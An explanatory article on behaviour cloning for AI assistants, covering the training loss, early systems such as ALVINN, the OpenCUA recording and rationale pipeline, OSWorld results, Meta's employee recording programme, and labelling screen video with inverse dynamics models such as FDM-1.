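# Behaviour cloning from human demonstrations: training AI assistants on recorded work, and how faithfully they follow the procedures people intended

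## What behaviour cloning is, and what it can be faithful to

Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method in which a model learns a task from records of people doing it. Each record pairs what a person had in front of them with what they did next. Training adjusts the model until it predicts those actions well, and the model can then do the task by carrying out its predictions. Engineers have used the method since about 1990 to steer vehicles and fly simulated aircraft. Companies that build AI assistants now use it, or a closely related method, to train language models to answer questions, write code and operate software.

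Cloning is attractive because nobody has to write down how to do the task or devise a way to score how well it is done. But an employer who records office work usually wants the assistant to follow a procedure that serves some purpose, not just to reproduce keystrokes. A model can reproduce nearly all the keystrokes and still get the procedure wrong, or follow the procedure and still defeat its purpose.

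### Demonstrations, policies and the loss

A *demonstration* is a record of what a person, the demonstrator, saw and did while doing a task. One complete run of the task forms a *trajectory*, a sequence (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T) in which each s is a situation and each a is the person's action in it. The number of steps, T, is the *horizon*. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), the demonstrator also has a policy. Nobody can inspect it, but imitation aims to produce a model whose policy is close to it.

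Training first breaks the trajectories up. Two hundred recorded invoices at twenty actions each become 4,000 separate pairs of situation and action. The trainer then looks for the model parameters that minimise the average loss over all M pairs:

average loss = −(1/M) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss for a single pair depends only on the probability the model gave to the action the person took. If the model gave it 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.00 nats. After each batch of pairs, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. For actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel, trainers commonly use the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions instead.

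Each pair enters the average separately, so the order of the steps does not itself affect the loss. Santana points out that this ignores the dependence between consecutive actions. A model can learn that payment comes after a check only if something in the situation, such as an open purchase order on the screen, shows that the check has happened. The loss also favours a policy that matches how often people took each action. If a clerk makes a check in 30 of 100 situations that look identical in the record, the policy with the lowest average loss checks with probability 0.3, whether or not checking was the right thing to do. No term in the formula represents the purpose of the work. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that learn to move among pedestrians, describes the task's objectives as only implicit in the demonstrated behaviour.

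The same formula covers language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, which makes the model itself the policy. Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on example outputs, is then behaviour cloning whenever the examples are demonstrations, and the model learns to copy them one token at a time. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), trainers of agents that operate websites typically apply the loss only to the tokens that make up an action the agent executes. By default, the paper's own experiments also apply the loss to the agent's written reasoning, and every token then carries equal weight, whether it belongs to an action or to filler in the reasoning.

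Behaviour cloning differs from two related methods. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions itself, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning, like cloning, starts from demonstrations, but it uses them to infer the goal behind the behaviour, and the model then pursues that goal.

### From road following to assistants

By the mid-1980s, software researchers were using the term "programming by demonstration" for teaching a computer a task by doing it in front of the computer. The simplest example is the macro recorder, which replays a fixed series of commands. Early robots similarly repeated positions through which a person had guided them, which was useful only on assembly lines where the parts never varied. A policy needed some form of learning to act sensibly in situations slightly different from the recorded ones.

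Accounts of behaviour cloning, including Sun and van der Schaar's, often trace it to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads instead of a person's driving, pairing each picture with the turn that would bring the van to the centre. He hoped that the network would later learn from a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that it could now do so in under five minutes by watching a person drive. Since a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings never showed how to recover from a drift, an early case of what researchers now call distribution shift. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes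 the remedy. Software shifted each camera image sideways to make fourteen more and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each one, so only one in fifteen new examples was an unaltered record of the driver.

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes another early system with a similar division of labour. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft thirty times, and their logs held about 90,000 events. A program derived rules for the controls from these logs, separately for each pilot because pilots fly the same plan in different ways. The rules could fly the aircraft from take-off to landing. But the researchers had divided the flight into seven stages in advance, and hand-written code decided when to move from one stage to the next, so the program learned the actions within each stage from the pilots but not the order of the stages.

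Current assistants go through cloning after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, and usually before reinforcement learning. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that some researchers regard pretraining itself as imitation, with the corpus as a set of expert demonstrations. Pretraining and cloning do use the same loss, though most text does not record anyone's work step by step. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, finds that the published recipes of strong open models put imitation before reinforcement learning. The stages can repeat. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a new round of fine-tuning on the reinforced model's best outputs, and reinforcement learning again. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a further stage between imitation and reinforcement learning,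 in which a larger model corrects, token by token, text that the smaller one has produced.

Fine-tuning data often contains less human work than the word "demonstration" suggests. Muse Glimmer learned from a mixture of synthetic and human-generated examples. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses written by other models, and commissioned no new human annotation. Training on such data uses the behaviour cloning loss, but much of what the model learns to imitate was written by other models.

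That recipe then used seven stages of reinforcement learning, and scores recorded during training give a rough idea of what each kind of training contributed. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 90.8% after fine-tuning alone and 88.0% after the reinforcement stage for reasoning. On IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, the reinforcement stage for instructions raised the score from 63.8% to 77.8%. Reinforcement learning may therefore be a large part of why current assistants follow written rules when they do.

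### One rule and two procedures

Suppose an accounts department has a written rule to match every invoice to a purchase order before paying it. The rule is meant to prevent wrong payments. An experienced clerk does the check for unfamiliar suppliers but skips it for suppliers they know. The department's practised procedure therefore differs from its written one, and a recording of the clerk contains only the practised one.

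Real offices show the same gap, and not only because people take shortcuts. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes an accounting office studied in the summer of 1979. Its procedure was to match each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, audit the figures, and then pay. An overdue invoice arrived for two items of an eight-item order, and the purchase order was missing. The receiving record listed all eight items as delivered, and the files showed payment for only two, but the supplier said the overdue invoice was the last. The clerk then noticed that an invoice in the paid file was the second page of two, and that its tax did not fit the items listed there. The lost first page must have covered the other four items. The supervisor told the clerk to ask the supplier for that page and to promise payment of the overdue bill.

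Nobody in this episode could carry out the procedure as it stood. They worked out what the office owed and then began completing the record. Suchman concludes that standard procedures concern "what things should come to", and not necessarily how to get there. Suchman offered this single case as suggestive, but unlike the example of the invented clerk, it makes the point that departing from the written steps can be competent.

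### Three kinds of fidelity

An assistant trained on the clerk's records could be faithful to several things. *Action fidelity* is how closely the model's individual actions match the demonstrator's, which here means clicking, typing and paying where the clerk did. *Procedural fidelity* is how closely the model's sequence of steps and checks matches the procedure people intended. *Goal fidelity* is how well the model's behaviour serves the procedure's purpose, in this case avoiding wrong payments.

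The intended procedure may be the written one or the one people practise. If the head of accounts knows about the clerk's shortcut and approves of it, the intended procedure is the one the clerk practises, but if the shortcut would alarm the head of accounts, it is the written one. The recordings cannot show which is intended, so a claim that an assistant "follows the procedure" is unclear unless it specifies which procedure.

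Researchers who study animal behaviour draw similar distinctions. *Social Learning in Horses* distinguishes imitation, which copies a demonstrator's movements, from program-level imitation, which copies a sequence of them, and from goal emulation, which reproduces the result by any means. Human children sometimes take action fidelity to an extreme and "overimitate", copying actions that contribute nothing to the result. *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens* notes that whether they do so depends on factors such as whether the action looks accidental and whether circumstances forced it on the demonstrator. The cloning loss doesn't account for these factors. If the clerk always opens their email before paying, the loss gives opening the email as much weight as opening the purchase order.

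The three kinds of fidelity come apart easily, as some possible assistants in the accounts department illustrate:

| What the assistant does | The clerk's actions | Practised procedure | Written procedure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check for known suppliers, and pays a forged invoice in a known supplier's name | Matches | Follows | Breaks | Fails |
| Checks every invoice, and stops the forgery because no purchase order exists | Differs | Departs | Follows | Serves |
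| Checks every invoice, and pays the same bill twice because both copies match the order | Differs | Departs | Follows | Fails |
| Makes the clerk's checks by database query instead of on screen, in a month when every invoice is genuine | Differs | Follows | Breaks | Serves |
| Ignores purchase orders, and confirms each bill with the colleague who ordered the goods | Differs | Departs | Breaks | Serves |

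Perfect action fidelity would guarantee that a model follows the practised procedure, but high average fidelity does not, because the average can hide a failure on one essential action. Suppose paying an unfamiliar supplier takes the clerk twenty actions, one of which is opening the purchase order. Model A gives probability 0.99 to each of the other nineteen actions and 0.05 to opening the order, with the remaining 0.95 on going straight to payment. Its average loss is 0.16 nats. Model B gives 0.8 to each of the twenty actions, for an average loss of 0.22 nats. A is the better clone by the training objective, but if each model takes its most probable action at every step, B does everything the clerk did, while A skips opening the order. More training on suitable records might well repair A, but its average loss would not reveal the fault.

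Lower action fidelity can even be an improvement. Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect" in the flight experiments. The pilots' logs contained many stray movements, caused by inconsistency and by correcting lapses of attention. The learning program apparently pruned these, so the resulting rules flew very smoothly. But pruning removes rare and irregular actions, which in an accounts office may include a clerk's check on a suspicious invoice.

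## Recording people at their computers and turning the record into training examples

Recording someone at a computer produces a video of the screen and a stream of mouse and keyboard signals, often thousands of them for a task of a few minutes. The example of 200 recorded invoices assumed that this record had already been turned into pairs of situation and action. To make those pairs, somebody has to decide which signals count as an action and which picture of the screen counts as the situation, and these decisions limit what a model can learn.

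Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, published every stage of this work, from the recording tool to the trained models. The project, by the University of Hong Kong, several other universities and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trains computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Companies that sell such agents mostly keep their data and training methods secret, so OpenCUA is one of the fullest public accounts of how to train an assistant on recorded work.

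### From raw signals to actions

OpenCUA's recorder runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer. It captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on screen used by software such as screen readers. Because the recorder logs actions directly, it avoids the need for an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions when only video exists. Afterwards the demonstrator reviews the recording, writes an instruction describing the goal, and uploads both.

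A program then shrinks the log by fixed rules. It joins consecutive key presses into one typed string, turns a combination such as Ctrl and C into one shortcut, and adds up scroll wheel movements into a single scroll. Mouse movements are mostly preparation for a click or a drag, so the program keeps only where they start and end. The result is a list of commands from a small vocabulary (click, double-click, drag, scroll, type, press a key and a few more), each with its details, such as the coordinates of a click. The program ends the list with "terminate", a command the demonstrator never gave, because a model also has to learn when to stop.

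Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ShowUI-Aloha*, show why such rules are needed by printing a raw log in which one use of the Ctrl key fills several lines within a second. Their program removes the stray single click that comes before a double-click and processes backspaces so that only the final text remains. If a clerk types an amount of 1,500, notices the mistake and changes it to 150, the cleaned record shows only 150. The amount is right, but the model gets no example of someone catching an error.

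Recordings also miss reading. When a clerk spends ten seconds comparing an invoice with a purchase order, both already on screen, the recorder has nothing to log. OpenCUA's action vocabulary includes a wait command, but the published breakdown of actions in 41,428 recordings lists no waits, and clicks make up roughly 60%. The comparison is the purpose of the check, yet it appears in the recording only as a pause between two clicks, and the training pairs omit that pause.

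In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to OpenCUA's reduction of recordings to separate screenshots. They argue that screenshots omit what happens on screen between actions, which a model would need to learn continuous cursor movements. Their collection keeps about 55 hours of uncut video at 30 frames per second, and the cursor's path, for about 10,000 tasks in 87 applications. Because the full record is kept, trainers can reduce it later without permanently losing detail. Nayak and colleagues leave the comparison between training on video and training on screenshots to future experiments, so it is still unclear whether the extra detail produces better agents.

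### Which picture goes with which action

Each action needs a picture of the screen as it was when the demonstrator decided what to do. The last frame before the click is too late, because the pointer is already on the button. If an invoice screen has Approve and Reject buttons and the training picture shows the pointer on Approve, a model can predict the click from the pointer's position without reading the invoice. Its loss would be close to zero, but it would not have learned when to approve. In use, the pointer stays where the model's own last action left it, so its position no longer indicates which button to click.

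OpenCUA's program goes back to when the mouse began to move, then searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame. This makes the training task harder, and the loss higher, than a careless choice of frame would.

Each training example also has to include enough of what happened earlier, because a screenshot of a payment form usually doesn't show whether anything was checked first. OpenCUA's models receive three screenshots by default, together with a short description of each earlier action, so the input can still include a line such as "open the purchase order" long after the order has left the screen. In tests, three screenshots worked much better than one, while using five added little and slowed training.

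### The AgentNet recordings

The public dataset, AgentNet, holds 22,625 tasks, with about 12,000 from Windows and about 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu Linux. After reduction, a task averages 18.6 steps. The recordings cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites, including Photoshop, Excel and Amazon. According to an analysis by GPT-4o, 30.6% of the tasks involve more than one application or site, and 12.9% need professional knowledge, so AgentNet mostly records general computer use.

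Earlier projects asked demonstrators for flawless runs. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement for OpenCUA because flawless runs contain no examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Pomerleau had the same problem when training a van on drivers who never left the middle of the road. Plain cloning of imperfect runs would teach the mistakes along with the corrections, so OpenCUA uses another model to compare the screen before and after each action and flag steps that look wrong or redundant. Training skips the flagged actions, but the explanations attached to later steps can refer back to them, so the trained model can learn to correct an error without learning to make it.

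The label "redundant" is risky when procedure matters. If a clerk opens a purchase order, finds that it matches and pays, the payment is the same as it would have been without the check. An inspecting model might well label the check redundant, and training would then leave it out. OpenCUA can therefore exclude actions that another model classifies as redundant, whereas Bain and Sammut's flight program pruned actions because they were irregular.

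### Reasons written after the fact

Wang and colleagues tested their agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The agent works on a real desktop, and a script then checks the computer's final state. An agent fine-tuned directly on the pairs of screenshot and action from about 27,000 recordings completed only 4.4% of the tasks. Adding more recordings of this kind helped little.

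The scores rose after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote an explanation for each recorded action. Claude received the goal, the history, the screenshots and the person's action, with a red mark where the person clicked and an enlarged picture of that spot. It then wrote reasoning that led up to the action, as if the person had not yet decided. Claude also checked for errors and rewrote the demonstrators' vaguer goals to fit what they had done. The new agent trained on both the explanations and the actions, and in use it writes its own explanation before it acts.

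With about 27,000 recordings and the full recipe, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 18.5%. The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. The rise from 4.4% to 45.0% can't be attributed to the explanations alone, because OpenCUA-72B was also trained on more recordings, a great deal of general text and image data, and 8,000 runs of computer tasks by OpenAI's o3 paired with a smaller model.

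Ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the others as steady as possible, give a fairer idea. These four all use Qwen2-VL-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model, and report scores on OSWorld:

| What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter model-written reasoning replaced by longer reasoning that looks back for errors | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Training on one format of explanation replaced by a mixture of three | 13.1% | 18.5% |
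| In use, the agent writes a thought before the action, not just the action | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 7,000 recordings increased to 27,000 | 9.8% | 18.5% |

Better reasoning raised the success rate by 3.8 percentage points, or about 14 of 369 tasks. But both agents in that comparison learned from reasoning written by a model, so the experiment compares better explanations with worse ones. The closest comparison with no explanations is the 4.4% result, but the full recipe differs from that one in other ways too. The gain from writing a thought before acting is small enough to be chance, because three runs of OpenCUA-7B under the same settings ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. The extra recordings were useful only with explanations, but they brought the biggest gain in the table, even though most of them came from Windows and macOS and OSWorld uses Ubuntu.

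All of this training was imitation, without reinforcement learning. People supplied the recorded actions, Claude supplied the reasons for them, and o3 supplied whole runs for the largest model. PC Agent-E, another agent trained on human recordings, also learned from alternative actions that Claude proposed.

The reasons Claude writes are its own, not the demonstrators'. Claude knows which action it has to explain, so it can produce a justification whether or not the person had that one in mind. For example, the clerk who pays without checking does so because they have dealt with the supplier for ten years. If nothing on the screen shows this, Claude might write that the invoice is complete and the amount looks reasonable, so the next step is to pay. The recorded action is unchanged, but the model has learned a reason to pay any invoice that looks complete, including a forged one from a stranger.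 If Claude had guessed correctly, the model could at least have learned to look for evidence that the supplier was familiar.

An invented reason can still be a good one if it leads to the right action in a new situation. A clerk may open purchase orders out of habit, and Claude, which has read plenty about accounting, might explain the check better than the clerk could. But a plausible but wrong reason would pass OpenCUA's quality control, which examines whether the explanation fits the screenshot and the recorded action.

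A click is one short line of code, while its explanation can run to more than a hundred words. If every token carries equal weight in the loss, most of the training consists of learning to predict Claude's prose. The explanations in CUA-Suite are even longer, averaging 497 words per step. Its 55 hours of video cover 10,000 tasks, or about 20 seconds per task. Nobody thinks 497 words between two clicks in a 20-second task, so these explanations cannot be a transcript of the demonstrator's thoughts, whoever wrote them.

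In one run from OpenCUA's evaluation, the agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It went to the Chrome Web Store and clicked "Sign In", writing that installing extensions often requires this. On the sign-in page, it wrote that signing in might not be needed and went back. It later switched on Developer mode, which revealed the correct button. The recovery fits Wang and colleagues' conjecture that the longer explanations help by improving self-correction. But the explanation for the wrong click was as fluent as the one for going back, so a supervisor reading along would have had little warning of the mistake.

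### Showing a recording to a model without training it

ShowUI-Aloha also uses explanations written after the recording, but it does not train on them. A model turns a single recording into a list of steps, each with a description of the screen, a presumed intention, the action and the expected result. GPT-4o then reads this list while it carries out a similar task. This is not behaviour cloning, but it tests more cleanly how much a recorded procedure helps a model that already knows a good deal.

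Testers adapted 361 OSWorld tasks. For each one, a person demonstrated a variant with different details, such as file names and folders, so that replaying the clicks would not work. The system completed 217 tasks, or 60.1%. On a set of 30 tasks, it completed 19 with the demonstration and 11 without it. That sample is small, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. A newer model may already be able to carry out more of these procedures and so gain less from a demonstration.

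Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which the demonstration supplied a missing step. The task was to edit a file and record the change in GitHub Desktop, a program that tracks file versions. An agent without a demonstration edited the file correctly but never copied it into the folder the program was monitoring. GitHub Desktop therefore detected no change, and the agent kept trying to record one. The agent with the demonstration copied the file first, as the person had done.

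The presumed intentions in the lists are simple. When the person clicks the taskbar search box, the model writes that the user intends to search. When the person types "GITHUB", it writes that the user wants to find and possibly open GitHub Desktop. It is quite easy to guess such intentions from a screen recording, but much harder to guess why a clerk trusted one invoice and queried another.

### What 45% was worth

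When Wang and colleagues reported OpenCUA-72B's score of 45.0%, it was the best of any open model and slightly above that of Claude 4 Sonnet, but their comparison already listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 61.4%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the same benchmark, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). In August, an agent from a company in Zhejiang, China, topped the OSWorld leaderboard with 90.2%, according to 赵 (2026) in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this rise came from imitating people, because the developers of the leading agents do not disclose how they trained them.

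A script that checks the final state can also be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were mistaken, mostly because the script had rejected a valid result. If OSWorld had the same error rate among its failures, a score of 45% would be about eight points too low. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many runs were wrongly marked as successes.

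The more important problem for fidelity is that a final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that pays the right invoice without opening the purchase order makes the same payment as one that checked the order first. OSWorld therefore measures a form of goal fidelity but hardly measures whether agents follow procedure. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead graded progress through more than 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

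OpenCUA has its own benchmark, AgentNetBench, which consists of 100 tasks held out from the recordings. At each step, the model sees the recorded screen and proposes an action, which counts as correct if it matches any action that annotators marked as acceptable. A click, for instance, has to land inside a box around the target. The benchmark measures how closely the model's actions follow the human demonstrations, with some allowance for different ways of working.

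A model can score much higher on single actions than on whole tasks. On AgentNetBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model not trained on AgentNet, chose an acceptable action 67.0% of the time, and OpenCUA-32B did so 79.1% of the time. On whole tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the same models scored 5.0% and 34.8%. The comparison is rough because the tasks come from different operating systems, but a 12-point difference in single actions accompanied a sevenfold difference in finished tasks. The two scores rise together across models, so AgentNetBench is an easy way to rank them, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a model will finish a particular job.

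OpenCUA-32B was particularly weak at recognising when to stop. It gave the "terminate" command at the right step in 55.7% of cases, compared with 80.0% for an OpenAI agent that had not trained on AgentNet. This may be partly because each recording contains many clicks but only one ending.

A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent will succeed at the same task twice. Wang and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter agent sixteen times with deliberate randomness switched off and only small differences in the starting conditions, such as the date. It solved 38.6% of the tasks at least once, but its success rate in a single attempt, which would matter more to an accounts department, was only 20.1%.

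Longer work remains difficult even for much stronger agents. The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes, while the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, an expense claim, a new email changes the requirements halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. The agents lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification that the task depended on, but they rarely had trouble clicking or typing. Recordings like AgentNet's offer little practice in avoiding these procedural failures because the recorded tasks are short. OpenCUA's annotators recorded roughly ten an hour.

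### Who supplies the recordings

OpenCUA drew on 634 people: 173 students, 294 workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and 167 people at four annotation companies, who supplied more than half of the recordings. The work took six months and cost about $20,000, a little under a dollar per task. Claude's explanations of that work cost another 60 cents per task, roughly two-thirds as much as the work itself.

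The annotators made up tasks for themselves rather than recording their ordinary jobs. They chose from a list of about 200 popular applications and websites, and sometimes used YouTube tutorials for help. The instructions called for tasks of more than 15 steps, and reviewers rejected any with fewer than five. Such recordings show how people operate software, but they are unlikely to include a supplier demanding payment or a missing purchase order, as in Suchman's accounting office. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators may not know the most efficient way to do a task. Requiring a minimum number of steps could favour longer methods, since one keyboard shortcut can replace several clicks.

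The rules on consent narrow the range further. Demonstrators sign a form that forbids them to record private information, and nothing leaves their computer until they choose to upload it. Staff and GPT-4o then screen each task and reject any that contains private material. These protections are sensible, but they exclude work like that of an accounts clerk, who has bank details and other companies' invoices on screen all day. The data also leaves out people who understand the risks and decline to take part, a bias that Wang and colleagues accept as a consequence of informed consent. CUA-Suite's experts devised tasks they would perform in a real work setting, but used only open-source applications so that anyone could freely reuse the data. Its bookkeeping tasks therefore use GnuCash, a free program, rather than the system a large company would run.

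An employer can avoid some of these gaps by recording its own staff. Meta tried this with its Model Capability Initiative, which it announced to employees in April 2026. The software logged keystrokes and mouse movements on work computers, and at first nobody could opt out. Meta argued that agents for everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers, and promised to use the data for nothing else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). In the internal announcement, it gave dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts as examples of things that models still did badly. The programme's stated aim was therefore closer to action fidelity than to learning the company's procedures, even though it recorded real work.

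Employees objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that models trained on the recordings would replace them. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request. More than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme.

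Meta paused the programme on 22 June after sensitive data became visible to the whole company, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). An engineer had discovered that staff could reach the collected data, including private conversations. A spokesperson said that Meta was investigating and had so far seen no sign of improper access by employees, according to TechNews' *Meta 追蹤員工計畫驚傳內洩隱私資料，緊急關閉並展開調查* (2026). The latest account, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), from mid-September, reports that the programme had not resumed two months after the pause. Meta described it as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so there is no result to compare with OpenCUA's.

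Compulsory recording would reduce the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, but letting employees pause the recorder introduces another bias. Someone in payroll who pauses it for every sensitive task will leave many recordings of calendar and email work but very few of payroll work. Someone training a model could easily mistake these gaps for breaks if they had only the data. Making participation optional would protect employees better but would bring back the volunteer bias, since those who opted out would probably differ from their colleagues in what they handle and how they work.

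People may also work differently when they know they are being recorded, though neither OpenCUA nor the reports on Meta measure this. In the accounts department, a clerk who normally skips the check for known suppliers might start opening every purchase order. The recordings would then show the written procedure, which would make them better demonstrations for an employer who wanted that procedure followed. But the recordings could also miss cases like the one Suchman observed, in which nobody could follow the written steps. Someone who expects a manager to look at the recording has a reason to leave such a case alone or settle it by telephone, which the recorder doesn't capture.

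## Learning from screen video that has no record of the actions

Paid annotators and monitored employees supply very little data compared with the video people have already recorded. The open collection of uncut video from Nayak and colleagues holds about 55 hours, while Standard Intelligence, a six-person company, has assembled 11 million hours of screen recordings. But a screen video contains no log of clicks and key presses, and cloning needs an action for each image of the screen. Several groups therefore train one model to infer the actions, then train an agent on the inferred actions.

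### Working out what someone did

First, people record a modest amount of work along with a full log of their mouse and keyboard input. A trainer uses these recordings to teach an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from what happens on screen. That model then labels a much larger body of video. Finally, the trainer applies behaviour cloning to the labelled video, treating the inferred actions as if they had been logged.

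This works because inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one. If o₁, …, o_T are the pictures in a video, the agent has to learn

π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t),

the probability of an action given everything up to that moment. The inverse dynamics model, or labeller, can learn

p(a_t | o₁, …, o_T),

with the rest of the video in view. When a K appears in a text box, somebody almost certainly pressed K. A copy command often leaves no mark on the screen, and becomes apparent only when the copied text turns up somewhere else, perhaps minutes later. Both examples come from Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*.

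The gap is wider for decisions. A model needs to know something about invoices to choose whether to pay one, but it only needs to recognise the confirmation on the next screen to infer that the clerk paid it. The labeller can therefore learn from comparatively few recordings, though its training doesn't require it to learn why clerks pay invoices.

Some actions remain ambiguous even with hindsight because several actions may produce similar outcomes, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. For example, pressing Enter and clicking OK can lead to the same screen.

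OpenAI first used the method at scale in 2022, in a project called Video PreTraining. Its labeller learned from 1,962 hours of video of the game Minecraft with logged actions, then labelled 70,000 hours of web video. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, credits this process with producing an agent that could mine diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. However, the cloned model could make diamond tools only after OpenAI trained it further with reinforcement learning.

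OpenAI's labeller got 90.6% of key presses right, but Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Keys*, object to single figures of this kind. In the driving game Trackmania, players press the forward key about four times as often as either steering key, so a labeller that always reported "forward" would score quite well on average. Their own best labeller was 93.8% accurate overall. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented presses, was 0.92 for the forward key but only 0.69 for the brake. They trained it on less than half an hour of Trackmania, so much larger labellers may do better on rare keys. If they didn't, the average could still hide the weakness, just as a low average loss can hide the fact that a model never opens the purchase order.

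### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, a computer-use agent, in February 2026. Contractors recorded 40,000 hours of screen work with the actions labelled, and the company used these recordings to train a model that labels the actions in screen video. That model then labelled a collection of 11 million hours of video. FDM-1 was trained on part of that collection, but the company has not published how much.

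The labeller uses masked diffusion. Every action in a stretch of video starts out blank, and the labeller predicts the actions from all the frames. Software fills in the most confident predictions, and the labeller uses them to predict the rest again, over 16 rounds. A key press whose letter is visible on the screen can be filled in early, while an ambiguous one can wait until the key presses around it are known. When the company tried a simpler training objective, typing errors were extremely common in the labels, probably because the model predicted each key independently of its neighbours.

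Mouse movements need different treatment because the pointer can travel any number of pixels between two frames. Software splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, measures each part as a share of the screen's width or height, and puts it in one of 49 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so FDM-1 copies the last adjustment before a click more precisely than a sweep across the screen. It also learns to predict where the next click will land, which keeps its movements on course.

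FDM-1 takes continuous video at 30 frames per second as input, and about an hour and forty minutes of it fits into a million tokens, whereas OpenCUA's agents receive three screenshots. FDM-1 also writes no reasoning before it acts, and the company did not start from a pretrained language model. Training did include about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, mainly to prepare the model for later instruction, but no transcript precedes most actions. FDM-1 therefore avoids learning reasons that another model invented for the demonstrator, but a supervisor has no written explanation to read. The announcement includes no result on OSWorld, so it is unknown whether this approach would do better than the 4.4% that OpenCUA's agent scored there without explanations.

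Standard Intelligence compared training on inferred labels with training on contractor recordings in six tests of its own, running each version of the model 5,000 times per test. Inferred labels gave better results at hitting targets with the mouse, manipulating interfaces and remembering symbols. On typing and verbal tasks, the model also improved with inferred labels, but more slowly than with contractor recordings. The company attributes the lag to noise from the labeller. It published the results as curves without numbers, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

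The curve for contractor data also stops early, because training had begun to repeat the same recordings. The comparison is between a huge collection with some wrong labels and a smaller one with exact labels. Trainers do face that choice, but the comparison does not show that an inferred click is as accurate as a logged one. The typing result would also matter more to an accounts department than to the average user of a drawing program, because one wrong digit in an account number can send money to a different account.

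The announcement describes no reinforcement learning, so FDM-1's abilities come from imitation. In demonstrations, it shaped a gear in the 3D program Blender and, after training on less than an hour of extra driving data, steered a car around a block in San Francisco with arrow keys. The training videos contained no delay between the screen and the user's response, so the company's engineers cut the delay in testing to 11 milliseconds. Otherwise, the model would have run with lag that was absent from its training data, a simple case of distribution shift.

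### VideoAgentTrek and Watch and Learn

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a labeller on 154 hours of OpenCUA's raw recordings to detect when an action happens and what type it is. A second model fills in the details, such as the position of a click or the text typed. They applied both models to 39,000 YouTube videos and obtained 1.52 million steps. GPT-5 then wrote a reason for each step, using the narration from one minute before the action to one minute after it as evidence.

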